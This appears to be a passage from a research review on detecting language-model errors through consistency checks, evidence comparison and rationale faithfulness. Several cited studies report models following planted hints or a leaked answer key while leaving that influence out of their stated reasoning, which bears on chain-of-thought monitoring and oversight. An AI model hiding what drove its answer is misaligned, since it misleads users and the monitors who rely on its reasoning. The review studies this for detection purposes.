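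The same experiment gives a reason to check the evidence behind a verdict. All three models called more of the claims incorrect without evidence than with it. GPT-5 did so 85% of the time from memory, but at most 75% with evidence. Every claim in the set was false, so a model could do well just by being suspicious of health claims or by remembering the published reviews. Two models might then agree on the right verdict without either having used the study.

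### Comparing a reply with other replies

Several well-known consistency checks compare model replies with each other instead of searching for evidence. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used samples from one model. GPT-3 wrote 238 short Wikipedia-style biographies, then 20 more versions of each. The method compares every sentence in the original biography with the 20 other versions. Like self-consistency, it relies on the assumption that errors vary more than facts.

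One version of the method uses an NLI model. The suspicion score for sentence *i* is

*S*(*i*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *P*(contradiction | sentence *i*, sample *n*),

where *N* is the number of samples. If four samples contradict a date of birth with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.7. The formula ignores the "neutral" label, so a sample that simply leaves out the date still gets a score somewhere between support and contradiction. Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, and then an omission can count as a lack of support.

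The method checks every statement in a biography, which has no single final answer to compare. The version that asked a language model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.4% for finding sentences with errors. Guessing would have scored 73.0%, because almost three-quarters of the sentences contained an error.

Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. This raised the score only slightly, to 93.6%. It helped more on a harder test, finding seriously wrong sentences in biographies that were not entirely invented. The score on that test was 53.2% with the model's own samples and 65.3% with Wikipedia. Checking for consistency was almost as good as checking against evidence for detecting errors in general, but not for finding the worst sentences in a partly accurate text.

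Samples from one model can repeat the same mistake, so *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds reworded questions and a second model to the consistency check. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5 repeatedly answers "no" when asked whether 3691 is prime, although it is. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly answers "yes", and the contradiction exposes the error.

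The wrong replies in this example also give different reasons. Two state that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and the third states that it is divisible by 7 and 19. If all these statements were true, 3691 would be a multiple of 7 × 13 × 19, or 1729, which it isn't. So the reasons conflict even though the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues count the three replies as consistent with one another because their method checks whether answers are equivalent.

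SAC3's results on prime numbers look better than they are. Rewording the questions raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994, but every number in the test was prime, and every wrong answer was a "no" that the researchers had added. A model that answered "yes" to every reworded question would have detected all the errors without knowing any arithmetic. The results on general-knowledge questions are more informative. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors by GPT-3.5:

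| What the check compares with the original answer | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| More samples from GPT-3.5 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5's answers to reworded questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| A second model's answers to the original and reworded questions | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| GPT-3.5's and the second model's answers to reworded questions, and the second model's to the original | 0.870 | 0.772 |

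The second model, Guanaco-33B, helped most on HotpotQA, where it was more accurate than GPT-3.5. It helped less on a set of questions about US senators because it often refused to answer.

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) checks each sentence of one model's reply against passages written by several other models, and gives more weight to models whose own samples are consistent. Its main purpose is to rank models by how much they invent, not to flag individual errors. On biographies, its ranking of ten models correlated at 0.82 with an overall ranking from ten existing measures, compared with 0.66 for SelfCheckGPT.

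The method assumes that independent models are unlikely to invent the same thing. But eight of the models in the biography test were versions of either Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, so they were far from independent. Asking the other models to find errors in the original passage had a correlation of only 0.57 and worked much worse than having them write their own passages.

### Newer methods and scores

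Goel, Schwartz and Qi combined all these ideas in FINCH-ZK, a system described in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025). Several models answer reworded versions of a prompt, and a judge model compares each sentence of the original reply with each answer. The judge scores the sentence 0 if the answer supports it, 1 if the answer contradicts it, and 0.5 if there is too little information to tell. This treats an omission as less suspicious than a contradiction, a distinction that many measures of reason disagreement don't make.

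On FELM, a set of 847 questions and replies with human labels, FINCH-ZK had an F1 of 65.1% for finding replies with errors, compared with 62.0% for an upgraded SelfCheckGPT. FINCH-ZK's score also fell to 62.0% when all the comparison answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet, so using several models added about three points. Comparing sentence by sentence had a larger effect. When the judge assessed each reply as a whole instead, the share of faulty replies it caught fell from 53.2% to 31.6%.

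Other recent methods compare less of the text. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) extends voting and semantic entropy to several models and reports that many combinations do substantially better than a single model. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses SelfCheckGPT's consistency check, but the judge checks only whether two replies name the same person, place or other answer, so it ignores conflicts elsewhere in the replies that the original method could have detected.

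To find out whether consistency or evidence detects more errors, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, tested both on the same answers. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, answered 500 questions from each of six sets. The evidence checks had to search Wikipedia for themselves. These are the average AUROCs over the twelve combinations of model and question set:

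| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, using an NLI model | 0.63 |
| Uncertainty in the model's word probabilities | 0.69 |
| Language model reading retrieved evidence | 0.65 |
| Small trained classifier reading retrieved evidence | 0.69 |
| Pipeline that combines both approaches | 0.76 |

SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.48 and 0.75 on these short factual answers, so its strong early results on biographies written by GPT-3 did not carry over. Semantic entropy averaged 0.49, far below its scores in other studies, which suggests that the details of the setup strongly affect the results.

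The combined pipeline did best because the two approaches make different mistakes. When a detector of one kind misjudged an answer, a detector of the other kind judged it correctly 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another detector of the same kind. In one case, a model correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in a film about the Grinch. The evidence check rejected this answer when its search found nothing about Momsen, and accepted it when a better search found the right passage. Consistency checks instead tend to flag correct answers as errors when the wording varies.

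### Disagreement among leading models

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) compared the verdicts of five leading models on claims people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform. Lenz published the study, and Jordanov is the company's chief executive. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people should not rely on a single chatbot to check facts, although it has released the data and code.

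The panel consisted of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. Claude Fable 5 gave no usable reply to 145 claims, so Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it on those. Each model chose a verdict from True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False. This left 997 claims with five verdicts each:

| Largest gap between two verdicts | Share of claims |
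|---|---|
| None (all five agree) | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 8% |
| Four steps (True and False) | 3% |

At least one model differed from the others on 63% of the claims, but most of these differences were between neighbouring labels. The gap was two steps or more on 23% of the claims. Gaps this large were most common for health claims (30%) and least common for history claims (13%).

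The models gave 76% of their verdicts a confidence rating of 9 or 10 out of 10, so high confidence from one model is a poor guide to whether the others agree on that claim. The lowest of the five ratings was much more informative, but a person who consults a single model does not see the other four. When at least one model gave a rating of 6 or less, the verdicts were two or more steps apart on 54% of claims, compared with only 3% when all five gave 9 or 10.

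The study can't show how well disagreement detects errors, because nobody has labelled the claims with correct verdicts. Jordanov and colleagues argue that at least one model must be wrong whenever two verdicts differ. This is convincing for True and False, but less so for True and Mostly True, which can both be reasonable descriptions of the same claim. The study also doesn't estimate how often all five models were wrong about the same claim. Asking the models about each claim's negation as well could expose some of these errors, because a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them.

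Each model also wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before its verdict, but Jordanov and colleagues compared only the verdicts and confidence ratings. They published the reasoning and sources, so researchers could see how often the models relied on conflicting evidence for the 365 claims on which they all agreed. Experts could then check whether the verdicts were wrong more often when the evidence conflicted.

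### Agreement among people

Human fact-checkers also disagree, so not every difference between models is a failure. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that AVeriTeC's annotators, who judged the same claims and chose from the same four verdicts, agreed with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.619.

Comparing the published verdicts of fact-checking organisations is harder, because they use different rating scales and word the claims they check differently. If one organisation checks whether crime doubled under a mayor and another checks whether violent crime doubled since 2020, they can reach opposite verdicts from the same statistics without either being wrong. A fair comparison requires matching the claims first and then converting the ratings to a common scale.

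In SelfCheckGPT, agreement between annotators depended on the labelling scale. When two people labelled the same sentences as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate, their kappa was 0.595. Merging the two kinds of inaccuracy raised it to 0.748, so much of their disagreement was about how serious an error was rather than whether there was one.

The Lenz panel shows a similar pattern. All five models agreed about half the time when most of them chose True or False, but at most 11% of the time when most chose one of the three labels in between. Lenz gave every model the same wording, but a claim can still have more than one reasonable meaning. The models' verdicts on "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" ranged from True to False. A fact-checker who checks whether any country allows people to own slaves may reach a different verdict from one who checks whether every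 country has a criminal law against it. Comparing their reasons would show that they had checked different claims.

People also mention different things when they describe the same material. For *CrossCheckGPT*, annotators independently described the sights and sounds in a set of videos, and GPT-4 compared their descriptions. About 63% of the facts in one person's description also appeared in another's, about 10% contradicted the other description, and the rest did neither. Most of the differences were therefore omissions, as they often are between models' rationales.

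### Checking what the evidence shows

Comparing evidence is most useful when a model has fabricated or misread a source. Ordinary software can catch an invented quotation by searching for it in the cited document, but a person or another model has to read a real quotation to judge whether it supports the claim.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) tests a system in which two models propose quotations for or against a claim and software checks that each quotation is real. Another model, the auditor, reads the quotations without being told which side they are meant to support. The system accepts a quotation only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's, so it uses disagreement about evidence to filter out bad reasons. It gives a verdict only if it has accepted at least one quotation.

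This allows an unusually direct comparison with voting, because every method read the same evidence for the same 300 claims:

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One small model, asked once | 186 |
| The same model, asked five times, with a vote | 196 |
| The same model, overruled when the audited evidence gives a verdict | 195 |
| Audited evidence alone | 153 to 164 |

Auditing the evidence improved the model's verdicts about as much as a simple vote did, at a similar cost. Used alone, the audit did worse because it gave no verdict on almost half of the claims. The verdicts it did give were right 77% to 81% of the time. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make these verdicts more reliable or their errors more independent of the original model's. The system also gives a person specific quotations to check, an advantage the counts don't measure.

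Automatic checkers often disagree about whether evidence supports a claim. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two of them to 2,000 claims made by Reddit's AI search tool. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims and the other for 11.0%, but only 8.7% were judged unsupported by both. For comments that the tool had retrieved but not shown to users, the checkers' agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.09.

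In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), an NLI model and a language model checked each scientific claim against the same five sentences. They agreed on only 31% to 38% of verdicts, depending on the language model. When they disagreed, the language model was right about 77% of the time and the NLI model about 13%. A cautious rule that changed every disputed verdict to "not enough evidence" corrected 117 errors across three language models but replaced 456 correct verdicts. As with the Labor Day claim, disagreement might have helped in choosing what to review, but it was a poor reason to change a verdict automatically.

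### Good sources that differ and bad sources that match

Comparing sources can raise false alarms and also miss errors. In the bridge example, a detector that looks for matching citations would flag the council minutes and the newspaper report as a disagreement, although they support each other. The detector should instead compare the dates given in the sources.

Matching evidence can also be false. Suppose ten travel websites copied the guidebook's date of 1948. Two models could cite different websites and appear to have independent support for the date. If the guidebook has a 10% chance of giving the wrong date, there is a 10% chance that all the websites that copied it are wrong, however many there are. Counting the websites doesn't help unless the checker also finds out where they got the date.

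*FinVeriQA* (2026) uses questions about company finances to measure how often wrong answers based on false evidence go undetected. It replaced correct figures in the evidence with false ones, then counted the wrong answers that passed without a warning. When all the evidence was corrupted, every answer was wrong, and without a check they all passed. Checking the answers against the same evidence still missed 65% of the errors, because that evidence contained the false figure. Checking against an independent source reduced this to 23%.

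Two models that read the same corrupted passage would probably give the same wrong figure and cite the same sentence for it, so comparing their reasons would not reveal the error.

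## Whether stated reasons show what produced the answer

A shared mistake is easy to trace when two fact-checkers quote the same corrupted passage, but the source of an answer is usually harder to find. A model may choose an option because of a familiar association or a cue in the prompt, then write a rationale that mentions neither. The argument for comparing reasons tends to assume that different rationales show that two models reached their answers differently. They do not show this if models often leave out what influenced their choice.

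*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the answer, whether or not the rationale is true. If a model uses a false drug mechanism to choose an answer and then states that mechanism, its rationale is faithful but false. Correct pharmacology would be an unfaithful rationale for an answer the model copied from a leaked key.

Researchers cannot look up what produced an answer, so they test it by changing the input. In one standard test, they plant a hint and check whether the rationale mentions it. In another, they remove a fact that the rationale cites and check whether the answer changes.

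### Planting a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual form of the hint test:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers add a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. The model answers again. Only the questions on which it switches to the hinted option count.
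4. A judge model reads the new rationale. If the hint doesn't appear there, the rationale counts as unfaithful.

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as the order of the answers could influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues damaged the written reasoning and found that models could often still reach the right answer. Duzan and Stickland (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that both studies are older than the models that now reason at length before answering.

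When Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, at least 80% of the rationales failed. But they argue that the test does not distinguish unfaithful rationales from incomplete ones, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They checked this by sampling repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention.

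Incomplete rationales are also a problem for a checker that compares reasons. If two samples both follow the professor but only one rationale mentions the professor, the rationales differ even though the answers have the same cause.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran the hint test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. Every model chose the hinted option more often than without the hint, and many of the rationales did not mention the hint. The rate at which the model followed the hint without mentioning it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and by 38 for GPT-5.5.

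Complex hints required a calculation. For example, the model might have to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. This gives 23 + 3 = 26 and a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. With complex hints, the rate at which most models followed a hint without mentioning it fell close to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

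Stated reasons therefore seem to reveal more about what produced an answer when the model needs written steps to reach it. Dhoot and colleagues caution that some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't work them out, or because reasoning in writing made them less likely to follow a hint.

### Whether a false step changes the answer

If the answer depends on the written steps, a false step should often lead to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct solutions from one small model, Gemma-2-9B, made one step false, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

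| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Continuations that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two sets. To separate the effect of difficulty, they also made numerical changes to arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of the resulting continuations ended in a wrong answer.

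On easy questions, then, a contradiction between two rationales may correctly reveal a false step but be little evidence of a wrong answer. It should be a more useful warning on hard questions. However, the experiment used planted errors, and a model may treat its own mistakes differently. The effect of difficulty was also weaker in a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, which resisted the planted errors better.

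If a model writes its answer before its explanation, the explanation could not have produced the answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, had five small models respond in this order to questions with stray words inserted. In one problem, Joan has nine balloons, Sally five and Jessica two. DeepSeek-R1-7B still gave the correct total of 16, but its explanation treated some of the stray text as a fourth person with two more balloons and reached 18.

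Averaged over three sets of questions, 4% to 14% of the answers that had been right stayed right while their explanations became wrong. A developer who wants to compare reasons should therefore ask for them before the answer, although the model may still not use them.

Comparing only the steps that affected the answer would help, but these are hard to identify by reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of a step by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup made no difference. A similar sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

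In solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, fewer than 2% of the steps had a clear effect. Du and colleagues trained other models to predict from the text which steps these were. Of the 0.5% of steps these models rated most important, 55% to 60% actually mattered when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. A checker that picked out the "decisive" step in each of two correct solutions would therefore often compare steps that made no difference.

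### Thinking text or visible answer

Many models now write a long *thinking text* before the answer that the user sees. The two can differ a great deal. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave twelve downloadable reasoning models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong option. Software searched both texts for words related to the hint:

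| | Hint in the visible answer | No hint in the visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint in the thinking text** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **No hint in the thinking text** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The share of cases with the hint only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

These figures are less precise than they look. Young counted every case in which the model chose the hinted wrong option, including those in which it would have chosen that option without the hint. The search terms included common words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, especially in thinking texts that were typically longer than 4,000 tokens.

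Many visible answers also contained no explanation. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash's reasoning correctly described the right main bronchus as wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which supported option A. The reasoning then mentioned that the supplied answer key gave C and settled on following the key. The visible answer was only "C", so it contained no reasons to compare with another model's.

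Comparing models' visible answers can give the opposite result from comparing their thinking texts. On a question about diabetic patients, two separately trained models, Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1, both chose the hinted option D, that these patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a catheter. In its visible answer, Step-3.5-Flash appealed to the supplied answer key, while DeepSeek-R1 said that diabetes makes urine more dilute, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits. A checker that read only these answers might count them as complementary reasons and become more confident in D. But in their thinking texts, both models had found medical support for option B, and DeepSeek-R1's explanation about dilute urine did not appear.

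The thinking text is therefore usually the better choice for detecting errors. In these examples, the most useful comparison is between a model's thinking text and its own final answer. If the thinking text supports A but the final answer is C, the answer is worth checking whatever other models wrote. Young suggests flagging any difference in content between the thinking text and the answer, but this would flag nearly every short answer. A narrower rule would flag an answer only when the thinking text supports a different option.

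Thinking texts contain ideas that the model tried and abandoned, so two of them may contradict each other only in their discarded parts. Their length also gives them more room to differ. A checker can't always get the full text. Duzan and Stickland note that for Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic's interface returned only a summary of the thinking. A summary can leave out the inconsistency that a checker is looking for, and comparing one model's summary with another's full text would create differences in detail unrelated to errors.

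Even a model's full reasoning text may leave out what produced its answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activations, from before it wrote any reasoning, to predict whether it would use a hint. They predicted this as well as another model that read the whole reasoning text. When the model used a hint, the hint may therefore have begun to influence it before it wrote the first step.

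### Removing a cited fact

Bolla and colleagues applied the second standard test to the clinical concepts that their six separately trained models cited for 150 exam questions. Their software removed one cited concept at a time from a question and asked the question again. They counted the concept as necessary if the answer changed.

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test, with rates ranging from 19.2% for symptoms to 31.8% for anatomical findings. Bolla and colleagues conclude that many of the cited concepts are justifications added after the fact.

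This conclusion is too strong, because a fact can contribute to an answer without being necessary. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the chest and a shadow on an X-ray would keep the diagnosis even if the fever were missing from the notes. The fever would fail the test, even though it was one of the doctor's real reasons.

The same point may explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Removing a concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (a score of 0.398) than when it was right (0.212). They suggest that models use shortcuts on the questions they get right. But a right answer may have more clues in its favour, while an uncertain model may switch answers after any small change to the input.

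Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword the questions without removing anything, which gives a rough idea of how often answers change for no good reason:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
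| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposedly important fact. Some of the concepts that passed the test may therefore have passed by chance. A better test would also remove details the model had not cited, and count only how much more often removing the cited ones changed the answer.

The software removed a concept by deleting explicit mentions of it, but other clues in the question might still point to the same concept. For the newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini also cited DiGeorge syndrome, and the test counted this concept as necessary. But the model inferred this diagnosis, and the case as printed doesn't mention it, so it is unclear what the software removed.

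With only 150 questions, the breakdowns by difficulty are also shaky. The hardest group contained 23 questions.

### How much a model's reasons differ from its own

The models described earlier agreed on 81% of the answers, while the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. But each model's overlap with itself across repeated runs was also only about 3% to 14%. This self-overlap can also serve as a baseline for individual pairs of models.

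Bolla and colleagues single out the five pairs with the largest gaps between agreement on answers and overlap in concepts. Setting these beside each model's overlap with itself gives the following:

| Pair of models | Same answer | Concept overlap between the two | Each model's overlap with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma | 94% | 0.09 | 0.06 and 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma | 91% | 0.07 | 0.14 and 0.07 |
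| DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma | 89% | 0.08 | 0.11 and 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini and MiniMax-M2.5 | 89% | 0.12 | 0.14 and 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 | 87% | 0.12 | 0.11 and 0.06 |

MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma shared slightly more concepts with each other than either shared with itself. On average, the six models' overlap with themselves was about 0.07, compared with 0.088 between different models. Bolla and colleagues may not have prepared the two kinds of lists in the same way, so the small difference means little.

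A simple correction is to subtract the overlap between two models from the average of their overlaps with themselves:

extra mismatch = ½ × (*S*ᴀᴀ + *S*ʙʙ) − *S*ᴀʙ,

where *S*ᴀʙ is the overlap between models A and B, and *S*ᴀᴀ and *S*ʙʙ are their overlaps with themselves. For MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma this is 0.065 − 0.09, or about −0.03, so there is no extra mismatch to explain. If each model had an overlap of 0.60 with itself and the two had an overlap of 0.20 with each other, the extra mismatch would be 0.40, and it would make sense to look for a real difference in their reasons. The correction requires at least two samples from each model, which makes the check more expensive.

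Differences in wording probably explain much of the variation in a single model's reasons, but perhaps not in DeepSeek-R1's. Its answers were as consistent as GPT-4o-mini's, but the average similarity of its rationales was 0.66, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) also cites earlier work in which larger models gave consistent answers but reasoned in unstable ways. A single model's reasons can therefore vary in substance, and that variation might be a sign of error. It would be a reason to sample the same model again, but it wouldn't show that two models disagree.

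### Rationales that support wrong verdicts

An unfaithful rationale might still reveal an error if it failed to support its own answer. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIMEAPE* that this seldom happens. They had twelve language models compare pairs of replies on criteria such as relevance and truthfulness and explain each verdict. They counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from a human annotator's preference.

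In one part of the study, people read 390 of the judges' rationales without seeing the replies and tried to work out which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers recovered that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. Most of these rationales were coherent arguments for the wrong verdict, so checking whether each one matched its verdict would have caught few of the errors.

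Comparing the judges' rationales with the human annotators' looks more promising. On a score based on natural language inference, rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23% of the human reasoning, while those for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39%. When a judge assessed all the criteria together, the contradiction score was also higher for wrong verdicts (12.9%) than for correct ones (7.1%).

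The lower coverage is weaker support for comparing reasons than it seems, because it may come from the difference in verdicts. The study defines a wrong verdict as one that differs from the human verdict, and two people who prefer different replies will naturally argue differently. To find out whether reasons add anything beyond the verdicts, researchers would have to compare the rationales of two judges that gave the same verdict, and use human preferences only to mark whether it was right.

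### Judges that label reasons

A checker that uses a model to compare reasons also depends on how well that model labels them. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* found near-perfect agreement between people and an AI inspector on whether answers were correct, but almost none on why a model had failed. The label they applied to failures was compositional collapse, which means that a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it.

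When a second group of native speakers relabelled the same solutions, the two groups agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.659, which suggests that the label was not too vague to apply. The low agreement came mostly from the inspector's instructions. When the same AI model was given the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

How software assigns labels can matter just as much. Half of the failures in the study showed evidence of more than one kind, but the software gave each only one label, from whichever matching test came first. Depending on the order of the tests, the share labelled compositional collapse ranged from 26% to 76%.

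Jia and Mu had a similar problem with the continuations that reached the right answer despite a false step. Their judge had to decide whether the model had silently ignored the step or openly corrected it. Rewording the judge's instructions raised the share labelled "silently ignored" from 4% to 89%. The rewording didn't affect the share of wrong answers, because checking an answer doesn't require interpreting the text around it.

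A judge that labels pairs of rationales as contradictory or complementary could be just as sensitive. People and models may agree more easily on whether two statements can both be true than on why a model failed, because the first question is narrower. Still, a developer should have at least two people label a sample under the same instructions as the judge. With only one person's labels, the developer can't tell whether disagreements with the judge come from a bad judge or a vague category.

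In the same study, following up a disagreement over labels for why solutions were wrong exposed an error in the translated questions. Two of the maths problems asked what share of some puppies had spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations had lost the words stating that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted. The official answer was 801 out of 900, or 89%, but the translated text supported 99 out of 900, or 11%. The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 affected solutions as compositional collapse, while the two groups of people gave that label to only 4 and 8. All the solutions were marked wrong against the official answer, so comparing marks would not have revealed the translation error.

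### Why an unfaithful rationale can still help

A good reply to much of this evidence is that a checker doesn't need to know where a false statement came from. The incompatible mechanisms for atropine, for example, cannot all be true, even if every model chose the drug from a memorised association and invented its mechanism afterwards. Young cites a similar argument by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it is not faithful.

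The reply fully justifies checking rationales that people will read and rely on, because a medical student who learns the wrong mechanism from a correct answer has still been misled. It is also compatible with detectors that use a rationale as evidence about the answer without assuming that it records the model's reasoning, such as the classifier trained on rationales for classroom labels.

But the reply applies to detecting false statements, which is different from detecting wrong answers. If a model invents its explanation after choosing an answer, the explanation can be false when the answer is right and true when the answer is wrong. Researchers therefore still have to measure, for each kind of task, whether contradictory explanations are more common when the answer is wrong. Jia and Mu's results suggest that this pattern is least likely on easy questions.

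The reply also doesn't make complementary reasons reassuring, because they still have to be independent. In the catheter example, DeepSeek-R1's visible answer gave a mechanism that the model had not used to choose D, so the mechanism added no independent support for D.

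## Shared training data and shared errors

A second model can expose a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors in their reasons as well as their answers. The main studies of this problem compare separately trained models rather than repeated samples from one model, but nearly all look only at answers.

### How often models share a wrong answer

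Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. This leaves out agreement on right answers, which would make any two accurate models look alike.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
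|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models had more similar errors. On HELM, the statistical model from Kim and colleagues implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Comparing the answers of more accurate models therefore exposes a smaller share of their mistakes.

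Random choice is a weak baseline because people who write exams choose wrong options that look plausible. Two models with nothing in common could both choose the most plausible one. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with Claude models using a stricter baseline, which kept each model's tendency to favour certain option letters, and the models still shared more wrong answers than expected. However, this baseline does not account for how plausible each wrong option is.

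Models can also appear to share an error because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of these cases, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they mean that when nearly all models choose the same answer and it is marked wrong, that answer is sometimes right.

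Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and chose wrong options at random, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) / 3, or about 41%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 70%, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

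Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, so the trend is not just a result of companies releasing several versions of one model.

Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. In the same study, nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key and gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that reads rationales could have the same bias and accept a false step because it would have made the same mistake.

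### What might cause the shared errors

Developers train their models on large, overlapping collections of web pages, so a falsehood that many pages repeat can end up in many models. This may have happened with the false claim that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass on mistakes as well as skills. They then tune their models in similar ways, often by rewarding replies that human raters prefer, which may give the models similar habits.

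These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues found that models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often when they came from the same company and about 8 points more often when they had the same base architecture. Models from one company usually share training data, tuning methods and staff, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

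When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. A common origin or shared training data would explain the match, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which, if either, is responsible.

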